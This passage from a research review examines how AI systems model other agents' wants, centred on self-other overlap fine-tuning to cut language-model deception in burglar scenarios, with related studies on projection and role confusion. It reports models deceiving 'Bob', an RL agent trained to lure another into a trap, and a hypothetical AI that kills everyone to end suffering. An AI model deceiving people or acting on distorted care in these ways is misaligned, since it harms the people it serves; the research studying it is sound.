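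The redrawn scenes also reveal some mistakes. In the second assistive game, the network sometimes drew the button as one of the learner's own pellets, as though the other agent wanted it. But the other agent could not use the button and was heading for the door behind it. The error did no obvious harm, since the learner could help by pressing the button, but it would not have shown up in a record of how often the door opened.

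Senadeera and colleagues name two situations in which EMOTE breaks down. If the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's, the learner will represent them crudely. If the two agents' goals have little in common, as when one collects objects and the other explores, there may be no good analogy between them. A human user's goals are likely to be more complex than an assistant's and different in kind.

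EMOTE can also get the size of a value wrong when it finds the right kind of analogy. An agent's movements show what it prefers but not how strongly, and EMOTE takes the strength from the learner's own scale. Suppose the worst outcome the assistant has learned about is a failed task, worth −3, and it matches the user's exhaustion to that. At a selfishness of 0.5, continuing scores 2.5 − 1.5 = +1, so the assistant carries on, although the true score is −1.5. More altruism does help here, because the assistant at least treats continuing as bad for her. But its selfishness has to fall below 3/8 before it lets her stop, compared with 8/13 if it used the correct value for her exhaustion.

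### Joe's cookie

In each of these methods, designers chose to make the agent model or value others by reference to itself. Millidge expects some concern for others to appear without this choice, but Byrnes thinks a competent learner soon loses that concern.

Byrnes gave a numerical version of his argument in an online exchange with Marc Carauleanu, lead author on the 2024 self-other overlap paper. In his example, an agent about to eat a cookie expects a value of 10, and eating it brings a reward of 10. When Joe is about to eat a cookie, the agent expects a value of 2, only because Joe's situation resembles its own. The agent then receives no reward when Joe eats the cookie.

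The agent learns by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards what actually follows. If nothing else of value follows the cookie, the rule is

new V = V + α(R − V),

where V is the prediction, R is the reward and α is the size of the step. For the agent's own cookie, R − V is 0, so the prediction stays at 10. For Joe's cookie, R − V is −2. Byrnes does not specify a step size, but with α = 0.5 the value of Joe's cookie falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25. After ten cookies it is about 0.002, and the agent no longer cares whether Joe gets one.

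The agent needs this correction to predict its own rewards, because a cookie in Joe's mouth does not feed it. But the mistaken value of 2 was also its only reason to be pleased for Joe. If only its own reward trains its values, the same signal that teaches it to tell Joe from itself also removes its concern for him.

That signal carries no information about what Joe likes. If Joe hated cookies and ate one out of politeness, the agent's reward would still be 0, and the value would still fall from 2 to 0. This training therefore removes both misplaced and well-placed concern, and doesn't change the agent's beliefs about Joe's tastes. The agent could still guess what Joe wants from what it wants, but no longer care whether he gets it.

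Empathic Deep Q-learning avoids this loss of concern because it recalculates the other's value from the swapped situation at every step, and the agent's own reward never corrects that estimate for being about someone else. However, nothing corrects the estimate when it is wrong about what the other wants, so the robot would go on caring about the cat but could keep believing that the cat would like to be plugged into the wall.

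### Whether the concern can survive

Carauleanu agreed that there is an incentive to unlearn the overlap, but he expected other incentives to outweigh it in AI systems, as they seem to in people. He suggested, with little confidence, that attitudes to risk might be one reason. In some experiments, monkeys gamble for small amounts of juice but avoid gambling for large amounts. When little is at stake, the appeal of a possible reward might similarly outweigh the small error of expecting a reward from Joe's cookie.

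Byrnes replied that there is no gamble. Someone who likes chocolate chip cookies but is indifferent to peanut butter ones will not take a cookie from a plate labelled "peanut butter" on the chance that the label is wrong, especially after a trusted friend has tasted one and confirmed the label. The difference between a cookie in a friend's mouth and one in one's own is even clearer. Byrnes seems right, since the risk matters only to an agent that is unsure who will eat the cookie. Carauleanu then agreed that the brain probably has special mechanisms that prevent the unlearning, though he did not know how they work.

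Byrnes allows that some reactions could last without much special protection. In the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, he imagines that a flash in the corner of your eye comes before a blow to the stomach 2% of the time. Tensing up is still worthwhile, because 50 needless flinches do less harm than one serious injury, so learning should weaken the reflex only slowly. This might explain why people wince when they see someone else get punched, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to keep making large sacrifices for others.

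In the discussion below *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge takes a more modest position than the essay's title suggests. He notes that people become desensitised with experience, and agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. He sees it as a natural "hook", an initial bit of concern that designers could strengthen through training. He also suggests that the brain might pass the signal to a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and then return a positive or negative reward.

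Byrnes's preferred explanation in the same discussion is that the brain detects when a thought is a simulation of someone else and then withholds the correction. If either proposal is right, an agent must recognise that a feeling concerns another person to keep caring about that person. It also needs this distinction between self and other to notice that the other person's tastes differ from its own.

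Another commenter on Millidge's essay doubts that the leak would produce concern. If an agent reuses its own value function to model other people, someone else's love of chocolate may make the agent want to eat chocolate, rather than want that person to have some. In the terms of the first section, their wants would have merged, but with the agent as the wrong recipient. This would lead to conflict when chocolate is scarce.

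This argument is about default learning, but an AI's designers can choose the reward. If they regularly gave the agent a reward of 2 for Joe's cookie, the prediction of 2 would be correct and training would preserve it. For example, developers could reward an assistant whenever its user is satisfied. Byrnes's objection to a similar proposal about human upbringing also applies here. An agent that is kind because it is rewarded for kindness may stop being kind when the situation changes. SOO fine-tuning trains for the overlap directly, so the agent's representations do not depend on reward alone.

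Keeping the concern would not guarantee good actions. In his exchange with Carauleanu, Byrnes described what an AI might do if it suffered whenever it saw a person suffer. It could painlessly kill everyone, which would end the suffering. It could learn to direct its attention elsewhere, as people with compassion fatigue may do. It could also empathise with imaginary friends who are always happy, and find them so much more satisfying than real people that it no longer had any use for us. In each case the AI may know well what people want, but its care is distorted because it has learned to improve its own reaction to them.

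## Training a language model to represent itself and others alike

Training on reward alone gradually reduced the value of Joe's cookie, but SOO fine-tuning trains for overlap directly. Developers apply it to language models, whose training data includes a great deal about what people want, so a fine-tuned model has more information it could use to avoid projecting than a robot that has learned only about batteries. The method clearly changes how models behave, but it is much less clear whether it makes them project, mainly because the model and the other party have the same goal in all the published experiments.

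### Making two prompts look alike inside the model

Carauleanu and colleagues run a model on two prompts that differ only in whom they are about. The first tells the model that it intends to steal some item, say a camera, and breaks off while asking which room it would recommend to itself. In the second, Bob intends to steal the camera, and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. At one chosen layer, the researchers record the output of attention, the part of a language model that passes information between words. This gives them one list of numbers for each prompt, and the loss is the mean squared error between the lists:

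SOO loss = (1/n) · Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where sᵢ and oᵢ are matching entries in the self and other lists, and n is the number of entries. Suppose the self prompt gives (2, 1, 0) and the Bob prompt gives (2, −1, 4). The differences are 0, 2 and −4, so the loss is (0 + 4 + 16)/3, or about 6.7. Gradient descent then changes the model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers this number. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone. Training all three of their models five times each took about 65 minutes.

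This procedure never shows the model a correct answer or rewards it for honesty. The training prompts don't even specify which room the camera is in.

The loss falls to zero if the Bob list becomes (2, 1, 0), if the self list becomes (2, −1, 4), or if both become (2, 0, 2). Carauleanu and colleagues hope for the first outcome, because they want a model to process prompts about Bob, whom it might deceive, more like prompts about itself, whom it has no reason to deceive. Changing the Bob list to match the self list makes sense for honesty, but doing the same for wants would be egocentric projection, because the model would attribute its own wants to Bob.

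### An honest answer or a confused one

In the main test's scenario, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one. The model's goal is to steal the expensive object and keep others from getting it, but Bob wants it too and asks where it is. Pointing him to the cheap object counts as deception. Fine-tuning cut deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.3% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.4% in Gemma-2-27B, and from 100% to 2.7% in CalmeRys-78B (the numbers in the names are the models' sizes in billions of weights). Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference.

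These effects are large, but the researchers' measure would count several kinds of model as honest. A truthful model would name the room with the expensive object, and so would a model trying to help Bob succeed. A model that had lost track of whom it was advising would also name that room, because it would choose as if for itself.

Two of the sample answers that Carauleanu and colleagues print don't read as if the fine-tuned model understood Bob's interests and decided to serve them. In one, the model sends Bob to the right room but adds that the plastic fork in the other room is "a decoy to mislead others". In the second, it names the right room for a gaming computer and explains that the computer is "likely to be in the room where it is used the most". The prompt already included the computer's location, so this sounds more like someone deciding where to look than someone giving directions.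 Two selected answers are weak evidence, though, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

An earlier workshop paper by Carauleanu and colleagues matched the model's outputs on the two prompts instead of its inner activations. Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, much as in the later version. The internal difference between self and other fell by 56%, compared with 27% in the later version, so the amount of overlap does not by itself predict how honestly the model will answer. The two versions also generalised differently. On a story about a treasure hunt, the earlier version cut Mistral's deception from 98.4% to 57.8%, while the later one left it at 99.7%. On a story about an escape room, the later version cut deception from 98.8% to 59.2%, while the earlier one left it at 94.6%. The two larger models, which only the later paper tested, almost stopped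 deceiving Bob in both stories.

### Where Bob thinks the object is

Carauleanu and colleagues recognised that training might merge a model's representations of itself and Bob so much that the model could no longer tell the two apart. They tested for this with a story called "Perspectives", in which the model and Bob are contestants on a game show. For example, the model finds a camera in the study, while Bob finds one in the kitchen, mentions it and hurries off. The host then asks the model where Bob thinks the camera is. A model that treated its own knowledge as Bob's would say the study.

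All three models answered perfectly before fine-tuning. Mistral and Gemma still did so afterwards, and CalmeRys fell to 95.2%. Carauleanu and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully merged their identity with Bob's, which seems right. But the test is easy, because the prompt states where Bob saw the object, and a model can answer by finding the room mentioned alongside his name. The test could therefore miss a partial merger that a harder question would reveal.

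The drop in CalmeRys might be an early sign of such a merger. The difference between its self and other activations fell by 47%, from 0.593 to 0.315. The same measure fell by 27% in Mistral and did not change in Gemma, although Gemma's attention layers showed a fall of about 30%. So the model with the largest internal change was also the only one to start making mistakes about Bob. If it wrongly named the room where it had found its own object, those mistakes were egocentric. General damage from fine-tuning could also explain them, but it doesn't fit especially well, because Gemma lost about as much as CalmeRys on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability (0.41 points compared with 0.46), and still made no mistakes about Bob. With only three models, the link between the internal change and the mistakes could easily be chance.

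The test is about beliefs. The story gives neither contestant a goal, so a model could score 100% and still attribute its own goals to Bob.

Even a version about wants would test only whether the model can identify them. Batteux and colleagues found that people went against their own predictions when they decided for a partner, and a model might likewise describe Bob's wishes correctly and then fail to act on them.

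### Everyone wants the same object

In every training pair, the model's goal in one prompt is Bob's goal in the other. If the model wants the camera in the first, Bob wants the camera in the second. Two quite different rules then lead to the same recommendation:

- Serve Bob's goal: recommend the room that has what Bob wants.
- Do for Bob what I would do for myself: recommend the room that has what I want.

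A model that learned the second rule would look just as helpful as one that learned the first, and the training would not favour either.

The test stories have the same limitation. Carauleanu and colleagues varied the burglar story in seven ways by changing Bob's name and the wording of the goals and the question, but both parties always want the expensive object. In the treasure hunt both want the treasure, and in the escape room both want the key. Only one of them can have the object, so the model and Bob are rivals in all these stories. That makes the stories good tests of deception, but the two are rivals only because they want the same thing.

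The reinforcement-learning experiment also gives both parties the same goal. A blue agent and a red agent each earn reward for approaching a goal landmark. Only blue can tell the goal from a fake landmark, so red follows blue. In the deceptive version, blue also earns reward when red is near the fake landmark, where red gets trapped. Blue therefore learns to lead red there before going to the goal.

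To apply SOO fine-tuning, the researchers recorded blue's activations when red was out of its sight. They then edited blue's observation to put red in view, recorded the activations again, and trained blue to make the two sets match. Afterwards, blue behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception stayed in place.

The "self" and "other" conditions in this experiment are actually blue alone and blue with red present. Blue learns to act in red's presence as it would alone, which doesn't require knowing what red wants. Red benefits because blue goes straight to a landmark they both want to reach. If red had wanted to reach the other landmark, the fine-tuned blue agent would have led it away from its goal without intending to deceive it. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises SOO fine-tuning on related grounds, calling it "primarily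 intuition-driven" and pointing out that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise warns that running someone else's situation through an agent's own network generalises poorly when the two have different tasks. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that never see one another's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what happens to the others. Its estimates can approximate the others' real rewards if every agent has the same reward function and each observation is arranged from the relevant agent's position.

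Carauleanu and colleagues make the same criticism of Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers another player's goal from its own policy. They object that it assumes similar reward structures and present SOO fine-tuning as needing fewer assumptions. The SOO loss does not assume similar reward structures, but all their experiments have them, so the experiments can't show how SOO fine-tuning performs when reward structures differ.

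### A test with different goals

Suppose the study contains a camera, the kitchen contains a cookbook, and the attic is empty. The model is told in its prompt that it wants the camera, that Bob wants the cookbook, and that it would rather Bob left with nothing. Bob must ask which room he should visit, not where the cookbook is, because the model could answer the second question correctly just by reporting a location.

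| What guides the model's answer | Both want the camera | Bob wants the cookbook |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's goal | Study | Kitchen |
| The model's own goal, applied to Bob | Study | Study |
| Keeping things from Bob | Kitchen or attic | Attic |

The middle column matches the existing experiments, where serving Bob and projecting onto him look the same. In the last column, serving him and projecting onto him lead to different rooms. The empty attic matters because, with only two rooms, a selfish model protecting the camera would send Bob to the kitchen and look considerate.

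If the fine-tuned model names the study, a tester can ask it in a separate conversation what Bob wants, so that the question doesn't influence the recommendation. The answer "the camera" would suggest goal misattribution, while "the cookbook" would suggest either distorted care or that the model has lost track of whom it is advising.

The tester would also need results from before fine-tuning, since the model may already project. A third set of models, given the same amount of training on matched prompts unrelated to self and other, would show whether any new errors come from overlap or from fine-tuning in general. The test could be small. With 250 stories before training and 250 after, a rise in projecting answers from 2% to 10% would be nearly four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

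It would help to leave what Bob wants out of the prompt in some stories. A model that guesses he wants the camera may then be making reasonable use of scarce evidence, as Dawes argued about people. The clearest sign of a problem would be a model that keeps recommending the study after Bob has asked for something to cook from.

Developers couldn't fix such a problem just by adding training pairs with different goals. The SOO loss penalises every difference between the two lists, so it would push the model to encode "I want the camera" and "Bob wants the cookbook" alike, when the model needs to distinguish them.

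### Who gets the sandwich

The best-known objection to SOO fine-tuning is that if the training succeeds in making "for Bob" look like "for me", the AI may do what Bob asked but for the wrong person. For example, if Bob asks for a sandwich, the AI may make one for itself. Byrnes thinks this problem is serious enough to rule out the whole proposal.

Unlike a sandwich, money, computing time and access to files are useful to an AI. If a user asks for access to a folder, an assistant that confuses her with itself might give itself access instead. The burglar test would not reveal this mistake, because a model that confused Bob with itself would still name the expensive room and count as honest.

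Defenders can reply that overlap doesn't have to be complete. The measurements support this, since more than half the original difference between self and other remained in each model. Mistral and Gemma also kept Bob's beliefs apart from their own. One reason to expect this is that a language model adds the output of each layer to a running total, so information about who is who can bypass the layer where the researchers apply the penalty.

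But measuring how much difference remains doesn't show which differences remain. A model could keep track of what Bob has seen but lose track of whom a payment is for. A 5% error rate, like that of CalmeRys's Perspectives answers, might be acceptable in a quiz but would be disastrous in a bank.

Sharing only part of a representation may be less dangerous than sharing all of it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) examined how a model encodes preferences when it plays different characters. It measured which tasks the model chose over others, then used a probe, a small program that reads a quantity from a model's activations, to predict how much the model favoured each task. A probe for the default Assistant character also predicted the preferences of other characters, so the model seems to encode "favoured" in a partly common way for all of them. To the extent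 that the characters favour different tasks, this suggests that a model can encode preference in a common way without giving every character the same preferences. However, the model was playing these characters, and it may use a different encoding for people it only reasons about.

A second defence is to add a performance term, an extra part of the loss that penalises changes to useful behaviour. Carauleanu and colleagues did this in the reinforcement-learning experiment, where the term measured how far the blue agent's movements had shifted from the original agent's. They did not use one for the language models but expect larger experiments to include one.

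The original agent was the deceptive one, so the extra term preserved its deception along with its skills. A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let x measure how far the agent has moved, from 0 for its original behaviour to 1 for behaviour with no difference between self and other. If the loss is

(1 − x)² + λx²,

where λ is the weight on preserving the original behaviour, it is smallest at x = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the agent moves halfway, and with λ = 3 only a quarter of the way. A heavier term protects more of the distinctions between self and other, including those that the agent uses to deceive.

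A performance term should work better against the sandwich error, because an ordinary language model already represents who asked for the sandwich, and staying close to that model would preserve this information. Users also notice when no sandwich arrives, so normal training would tend to correct the mistake. So "sinks the whole proposal" seems too strong, at least for errors that users can easily see. Projected wants are harder to catch. If an assistant talks a tired user into finishing her report, she gets a finished report and may even thank the assistant, and a performance term based on such outcomes would score the episode as a success.

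The last reply is that people represent themselves and others in overlapping ways and seldom make the sandwich mistake. The human studies support this. Mothers' own sensations influenced how they rated their children's, but a mother who feels cold tells her child to put on another layer rather than putting it on herself in the child's place. People do often make a milder version of the mistake, such as giving a friend the filling they would have chosen for themselves. They also have a safeguard that an AI lacks, because a person who eats a friend's sandwich can feel that it filled her own stomach.

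Language models sometimes lose track of their role even without SOO fine-tuning. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and supply contracts, one as the customer and the other as the seller. Across more than 2,500 conversations, agents sometimes dropped their role and began to talk or decide like their partner. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent started to sound like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The rate of these failures ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. It averaged 32.8% among models that reason at length before answering, and more reasoning did not lower it. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, so a developer who counted only deals would have missed the problem.

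Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on another language model to spot these lapses, though it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the newer ones did much better. GPT-5, for example, had a lapse rate of 2–10%.

An echoing agent takes on its partner's role but does not take its partner's benefit, so echoing differs from the sandwich error. It may not involve confusion between self and other at all. Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents, and the researchers suggest that training data may emphasise the business side of such conversations. If so, a customer's agent that starts to sound like a hotel may be reverting to the role it saw most in training. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a language model will keep track of whose side it is on as reliably as a person does.

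Telling the agents to represent only the customer's interests helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Making them state their role in every message worked better, cutting echoing to about 9% in the models tested this way. A similar reminder might help an assistant remember whom a sandwich is for, but the assistant would still have to find out what that person wants in it.

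## Whether present language models project their own views onto people

An ordinary language model may already use its own preferences to estimate other people's, so a tester who finds projection after SOO fine-tuning needs to know how much the model projected before. Models make several errors that look like projection, but there is little evidence that they project preferences, because the main studies don't compare what a model prefers with what it expects people to prefer.

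### The 1977 stories again

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four leading models of early 2024 the four stories from Ross and colleagues' experiment. They told each model to answer as one of 40 invented students, who differed in name, gender and whether they were Korean or European American.

The original participants chose an option for themselves. This didn't work with the models because they nearly always chose the same option, which left no second group to compare. All 40 of GPT-4's students wrote the term paper alone, for example, and all 40 contested the speeding fine. The researchers instead told the model which option its character had chosen and asked what percentage of the public would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the character had supposedly chosen it.

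| Story | People (1977) | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 (n.s.) | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 (n.s.) |
| Supermarket commercial | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Speeding fine | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 (n.s.) | 0.0 (n.s.) | 9.3 |
| Space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Each model showed a significant effect in three of the four stories. The models' average gaps across the stories ranged from 7.5 to 13.7 points, compared with 17.2 for people. Choi and colleagues also give 17.2 as the human gap for the space programme story, but that is the 1977 average for all four stories. The correct figure is 8.9, so three of the models showed at least as large an effect as people did on that story.

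### A choice the model did not make

A model told that its character signed the release has information about one person's choice. By Dawes's argument, one such choice can justify a gap of up to 33 points, though these models were trained on a great deal of text about people and should probably give it less weight. The experiment shows how a model treats a choice stated in its prompt, and that choice may have nothing to do with what the model's training has led it to favour. The gap also varied with the character's background. In the supermarket story, Claude 3's gap was 31 points when it played Korean students and 20 when it played Americans.

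Choi and colleagues mention in a footnote that free choices also produced the effect when a model's characters chose both options. But that happened in only four of the sixteen combinations of model and story.

Their figures allow a rough check on whether the models project their real preferences. In fifteen combinations, the model usually made the same choice when free to choose, and its estimate after being assigned that choice can be compared with what the students of 1977 did. The model overestimated how many people shared its choice in five cases, underestimated it in eight, and was almost exactly right in two. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral always contested the fine, yet they expected between 56.5% and 70% of people to pay it, when only 46% of the students did. Claude 3 and Mixtral never signed the release and expected about 36% of people to sign, when 66% did. This check can't rule projection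 out, because students of 1977 are a poor benchmark for today's public and the models often answered about 60% whatever the question. But it does show that the false consensus effect in the table is weak evidence about whether a model expects people to share its own preferences.

Choi and colleagues also tried to change the effect by rewording the prompts. When they added reasons against the character's choice, the supermarket gap reversed in all four models. In Claude 3, it went from 25.5 to −29.5 points. Adding irrelevant text raised the gap in Llama 2 from 1 point to 37. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4's gap on the space programme from 20 points to 0.3, but when GPT-4 also had to reconsider its reasoning, its gap on the supermarket story rose from 8.3 to 24.5. Because the effect changes so much with the wording, it is unlikely to reflect a stable view of what people want. Developers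 have since replaced all four models, so the size of the effect in 2024 is weak evidence about current systems.

### What would show projection

A proper test needs three measurements on each of many questions: the share of people who prefer an option (h), how strongly the model prefers it (m), and the share of people the model predicts will prefer it (p). The tester can then fit

p = a + b·h + c·m.

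If c is positive, the model predicts more support for options it prefers, even among options that are equally popular with people. Suppose 40% of people would work through the evening to finish a task, and 40% would skip lunch to finish it. A model that favours working late but not skipping lunch might predict 55% for the first and 35% for the second. The 20-point difference can't come from real opinion, which is the same for both.

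Testing for projection requires measuring a model's own view, its estimate of people's views, and people's actual views. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that many models put Kamala Harris's favourable rating in the 2024 US election at 60–80% or more, when polls showed opinion almost evenly divided. Models that liked Harris could have been projecting, but the study didn't measure the models' own preferences, and it notes that they may have reproduced a slant in their training data.

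Even a positive c wouldn't prove that the preference causes the error. If keen workers wrote much of the training text, a model might learn from it both to favour finishing tasks and to expect that others do. A stronger test would be to change the model's preference through extra training that doesn't mention people, then check whether its predictions also changed. Trilla and colleagues ran a similar test on people, changing participants' moods before asking them to judge faces.

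The tester should measure the model's preference from repeated choices, since its description of itself may be unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The models predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" just as accurately as their own, and they gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. A model asked for its own preferences might likewise describe those of a typical assistant.

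### Expecting people to be more rational than they are

The closest study to this design, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), used 9,831 choices that people had made between gambles. Models predicted what a participant would choose and, in a separate task, chose as if they were participants themselves. Liu and colleagues compared both the predictions and the choices with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so someone following the rule would choose it over a certain $5.

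When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated with this rule at 0.94 and its own choices at 0.90, but people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. So the model chose rationally, expected people to do the same, and was often wrong, which is what projection would produce. Because its predictions and its own choices both followed the rule so closely, they must also have correlated with each other, at about 0.70 or higher.

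But the model could have made the same predictions without consulting its own choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the rule fell to 0.28, so the model may have worked out the expected values and reported the better gamble. It may also have learned the error from people, who also overestimate how rational others are. When GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with human inferences. GPT-4o also predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people actually did. A model that applied its own choices to everyone would have predicted the same choices for both.

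The most informative gambles would be those where the model's own choice broke the rule. If the model predicted that people would also break the rule on those gambles, that would be much better evidence of projection than the high overall correlations.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Strategizing with AI*. They had five models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, someone who expects the others to reason that far should pick 22, and so on down towards 0. The models treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do, and often lost by playing "too smart" (HSE University, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*). However, a player's number depends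 on both their own reasoning and what they expect of others, so the game can't show that the models' expectations came from their own reasoning. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite a different game in which models were less sophisticated than people.

Whatever causes it, overrating people's rationality could lead to goal misattribution, because an assistant would mistake a user's lapses for her wishes.

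### Knowing what a character cannot know

Researchers have tested newer models for a related error, the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something struggle to judge what someone without that knowledge believes. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave GPT-5 a classic task on which people show this bias and found that the model showed none.

Models also make this error when they speak for someone else. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play game characters who are near a conversation they can't understand or hear. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who knows no Spanish, what the mechanics said. Each scene has a second version with a different hidden fact. Zhang subtracted the share of replies that named the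 other version's fact from the share that named the scene's own fact, to cancel out lucky guesses.

The leak across 11 fairly small open-weight models was 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 for speech out of earshot. In a separate test, the models mostly stated the limits of their character's perception correctly, but in the foreign-language scenes where they did so, the leak was still 68 points. GPT-6 Sol leaked at 1 point or less and Claude Opus 5.5 at no more than 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in the foreign-language scenes, which fell to 3 with more reasoning. Changing the layout and wording of the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from 0 to 21 points, so even a strong model's low leak can depend on details that shouldn't matter.

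These models projected their knowledge onto the character, but not their wants. They may not even have confused themselves with the character, because almost as much of their knowledge got into the character's line when Zhang asked them to write it from the position of the scene's author.

### Favouring oneself and rewarding the wrong things

A model can favour itself without assuming that other people favour it too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) asked models to match their own names and their rivals' names with good and bad words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured itself in about 90% or more of its answers. The preference disappeared when it was tested through the programming interface, where it couldn't identify which model it was. It favoured itself again when told it was ChatGPT, and it favoured Gemini almost every time when told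 it was Gemini.

This is a bias in how models rate themselves. It is not evidence of what they think other people like, since a model could rate itself highly while correctly predicting that most users prefer its rival. But the result matters for testing, because a single line changed what the model treated as itself. A tester who measures a model's preferences under one identity and its predictions under another may be comparing two different characters.

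Reward models, which developers train to predict which of two replies people will prefer, show a different mismatch. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's. Across all the features, models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

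A reward model's preference is already its prediction of what people want, so it has no separate preference to project. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of the mismatch to training data. For example, when only one of two replies in that data used a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time, and a reward model can turn such a modest tendency into a strong rule. But if developers use the reward model to train an assistant, the assistant could acquire a preference for long, vague replies that its users don't share, and it could project that preference onto them.

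There is also evidence that models put their own opinions into work they do for people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models told to improve people's posts without changing the meaning shifted the opinions in them. These shifts correlated at 0.41 with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. The correlation is far from perfect. On atheism, for example, the models expressed a favourable opinion but tended to slant people's posts against it. The models weren't asked what the writers believed, so the shifts could come from goal misattribution, distorted care, or a habit of style unrelated to the writer.

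### Separate representations of self and others

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it keeps other people's views apart from its own. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. They then trained probes on the model's attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, to detect what was really in the jug and what Noor believed was in it.

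Many attention heads encoded what was true in the story, but most had no usable information about Noor's belief. Probes on a group of heads in the middle layers detected that belief with over 80% accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards a state in which Noor believes something untrue, the model's accuracy on stories with a false belief rose from 33% to 66%, so the model does use these representations. Its accuracy on stories where Noor saw the swap fell from 95% to 85%. Mistral-7B had a perfect score on the Perspectives test before fine-tuning, so its 33% here suggests that the Perspectives test was easy.

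According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models and those trained to follow instructions represent beliefs more reliably. But irrelevant changes in wording still disturb how they represent another person's belief, while their representation of the facts stays fairly stable. The representation of the other person's belief therefore seems more fragile, and merging the two might damage it first. However, "self" in this research means the view of a reader who knows the whole story, so the results don't show whether models separate their own wants from other people's.

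Emotions seem to work differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent general emotion concepts such as "sad" or "calm". The patterns track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and aren't tied to any one person, including the assistant. To link an emotion to a person, the model has to use earlier parts of the conversation. The commentary *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament* adds that the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, so the distinction depends on whose turn it is and not specifically on whether the emotions are the model's own.

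The same patterns affect the model's preferences. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity made it rank that activity higher, and adding the "hostile" pattern made it rank the activity lower. If a user's distress activates a pattern that also shapes the model's own choices, altercentric bias could occur without any merging, though this experiment didn't test for it.

The starting point also changes during training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences about feelings, such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". The "I" versions were more likely after the first stage of training, on general text, but the "you" versions were more likely after the later stages that turned the model into an assistant. Developers must therefore measure the baseline for SOO fine-tuning on the exact model they start from.

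### How closely models' preferences match people's

Projection does less harm when the two parties want similar things, as the error formula showed, and models learn from human writing. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested several families of models with experiments that economists had designed to reveal human biases. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On tasks about beliefs, such as forecasting, they often gave rational answers where people make mistakes. Such a model might use its own answers to predict people's preferences fairly well but their reasoning badly.

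Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the context of a choice affects models much as it affects people, but that models respond differently to the features of the options. It warns that a model and a person can make the same choice for different reasons, and so may choose differently the next time. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models' answers persistently differ from the spread of human opinion, although careful prompting and further training can reduce the gap.

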